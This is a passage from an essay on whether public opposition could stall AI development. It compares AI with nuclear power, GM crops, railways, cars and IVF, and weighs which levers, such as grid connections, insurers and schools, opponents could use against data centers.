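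Governments also want AI more than most European governments wanted GM crops. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the US government has invested directly in AI companies, helped them sell abroad and backed a $1 billion loan to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island for Microsoft's data centers. State interest can matter a lot, as it did with nuclear weapons. The superpowers kept expanding their arsenals through years of protest, even as American utilities stopped ordering reactors.

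States sometimes give up a technology they consider strategic. Sweden was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but formally abandoned the program in 1968. *Efficacy of AI activism*, an essay by someone who has taken part in AI protests, attributes the decision to cost, doubts about whether a small arsenal would deter anyone, and a change in public opinion. The author is unsure how much protesters contributed.

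### Speed, and moving abroad

Public controversy seems to arrive sooner with each technology. Bauer estimated that in Europe it followed the first innovations by about 20 years for nuclear power, 12 to 15 for computing and 8 to 10 for biotechnology. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a little over three years later most Americans opposed a local data center. Counting from earlier AI products would make the gap longer. AI developers move even faster than the controversy, whereas a reactor design could stay in use for decades, which gave regulators time to write rules for it and opponents time to study its weaknesses.

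*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats speed of spread as the key difference between AI and nuclear technology. It points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex plants, but AI models spread easily once developers release their weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. That argument applies to models people already have, but much less to the next model, which developers still have to train on chips that governments can find.

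If the United States stopped, other countries could continue, as France did with reactors. The Washington Examiner objects that Americans can pause their own data centers but cannot call a "global timeout". Klee answered a similar objection by predicting that Chinese officials would suppress AI themselves if they came to see it as a threat to their control. He cites their crackdown on China's technology companies as evidence that they will sacrifice growth for control. But China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and for Klee to be right, its government would have to start seeing AI as more of a danger than an advantage.

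American developers could not easily move all their computing abroad. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* argues that Gulf states may still offer light regulation but can no longer promise geopolitical stability. But Gradient Flow's *Why data centers became the face of the AI backlash* warns that some computing may move to places with less accountability.

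### Technologies that spread despite hostility

Nuclear power and GM crops became standard examples because they stalled. Among stalled technologies alone, hostility and stalling will appear to go together, so a fair test has to include technologies that spread despite public hostility. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) puts the Luddites at one end of a scale, as an example of a futile backlash, and nuclear power at the other.

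Railways are a close match for data centers, and IAPP's *What can history teach us about data center resistance* also draws this parallel. Landowners and canal companies helped defeat the first bill for a railway between Liverpool and Manchester in 1825. Parliament passed a revised bill the next year, and the line opened in 1830. In the United States, farmers angry about freight charges won state limits on rates in the 1870s and a federal regulator in 1887. The American network still roughly tripled between 1870 and 1890, from about 53,000 miles to more than 160,000.

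Early cars provoked public anger over road deaths. Digital Native's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* cites a widely repeated claim that more Americans died in car accidents in the four years after the First World War than had died in battle in France. In 1923, voters in Cincinnati rejected a proposal to require devices that would limit cars to 25 miles an hour. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars from 1900 to 1925, but this did nothing to slow carmakers. The number of registered cars in the United States rose from about 8 million in 1920 to 23 million in 1930.

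In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body, is often cited as a case where fear disappeared quickly. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* reports that in a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought producing "test tube babies" was against God's will. In the 1970s the US government halted funding for IVF research. But a month after the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978, 60 percent of Americans approved of the procedure. In Australia, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 percent in 1981 to 86 percent in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. People could see the benefit, and private clinics could work without federal research money.

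IVF may not have met enough hostility to be a good test. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy birthday Louise* argues that some people are rewriting history and that the first reaction was wonder and hope. The center is critical of human genetic engineering, so it has a reason to resist the idea that fears of new reproductive technology always fade. But Gallup also describes the American reaction in 1978 as mostly favorable.

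People can just as easily choose only the cases where critics lost. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, writes that every new technology brings an overblown panic, and recalls 1940s newspapers that called the first computers a "controlled monster". A reader of *Efficacy of AI activism* pointed out that technologies opponents stop early are easy to forget, because people later assume they were never going to work. In 2021, Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight in Sweden as a first step toward testing whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth. They put it on hold after environmental groups and the Saami Council, an Indigenous organization, objected. The flight never took place, and few people would list it among technologies that protest stopped.

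How strongly public hostility predicts that a technology will stall depends on how often the public was also hostile to technologies that spread. Suppose one in ten technologies stalls, and the public is hostile to nine in ten of those that stall and six in ten of those that spread. Learning that the public is hostile to a technology would then raise the estimated chance that it stalls from 10 percent to only about 14 percent. If the public were hostile to two in ten of those that spread, the estimate would rise to 33 percent.

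Nobody has reliable figures for these rates, but the economist Paul Krugman argues in *Чому всі ненавидять штучний інтелект?*, the Ukrainian version of a 2026 column, that Americans usually welcomed earlier information technology. He cites a 2015 Pew survey in which 71 percent said technology companies had a positive effect on the country and 17 percent said a negative one. If he is right that hostility to AI is unusual, it is stronger evidence of trouble for AI than the history of complaints about railways or cars would suggest.

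### What opponents could refuse besides data centers

A single decision by a supermarket buyer or a reactor regulator could determine whether many people got GM food or nuclear power. Opponents of AI could appeal to several possible equivalents, but most of these control only how people use AI.

| Target | Who decides | What a refusal would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | School districts and education ministries | Use |
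| Hospitals | Managers and health regulators | Use |
| Public procurement | Government agencies | Use, and some revenue |
| Insurers | A small number of large companies | Mostly use, unless developers must have insurance |
| Grid connections | Grid operators and energy regulators | Development |

New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban four months later. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy. Such rules can protect pupils and patients, but they don't reduce the chips or researchers available to developers. Public agencies have had little financial leverage either. The same month, OpenAI offered its chatbot to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, so losing those sales would have cost it almost nothing at the time.

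Insurers could influence AI development, as they did nuclear power. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the full cost of a possible reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build without that cover. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability and provided up to $500 million of federal money on top of $60 million of private insurance. In late 2025, several large insurers asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. Those exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI. Insurers could delay development if a law required developers to be insured before training or releasing a model, but Congress could again cap the liability.

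A grid connection is the nearest equivalent to a reactor license, because a data center needs power and a single operator or regulator can refuse the connection. But unlike a utility without a reactor license, a data center developer without a grid connection can still build, by installing its own turbines.

Some critics of the industry think blocking data centers is the wrong approach. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls it a "tempting shortcut" and says the harder task is to build democratic oversight of how AI develops. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use the time to gather data and make companies more open. Still, blocking data centers has a clear advantage for people who want to slow AI, because many towns can already refuse a building, while oversight of development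 would need laws that Congress has not passed.
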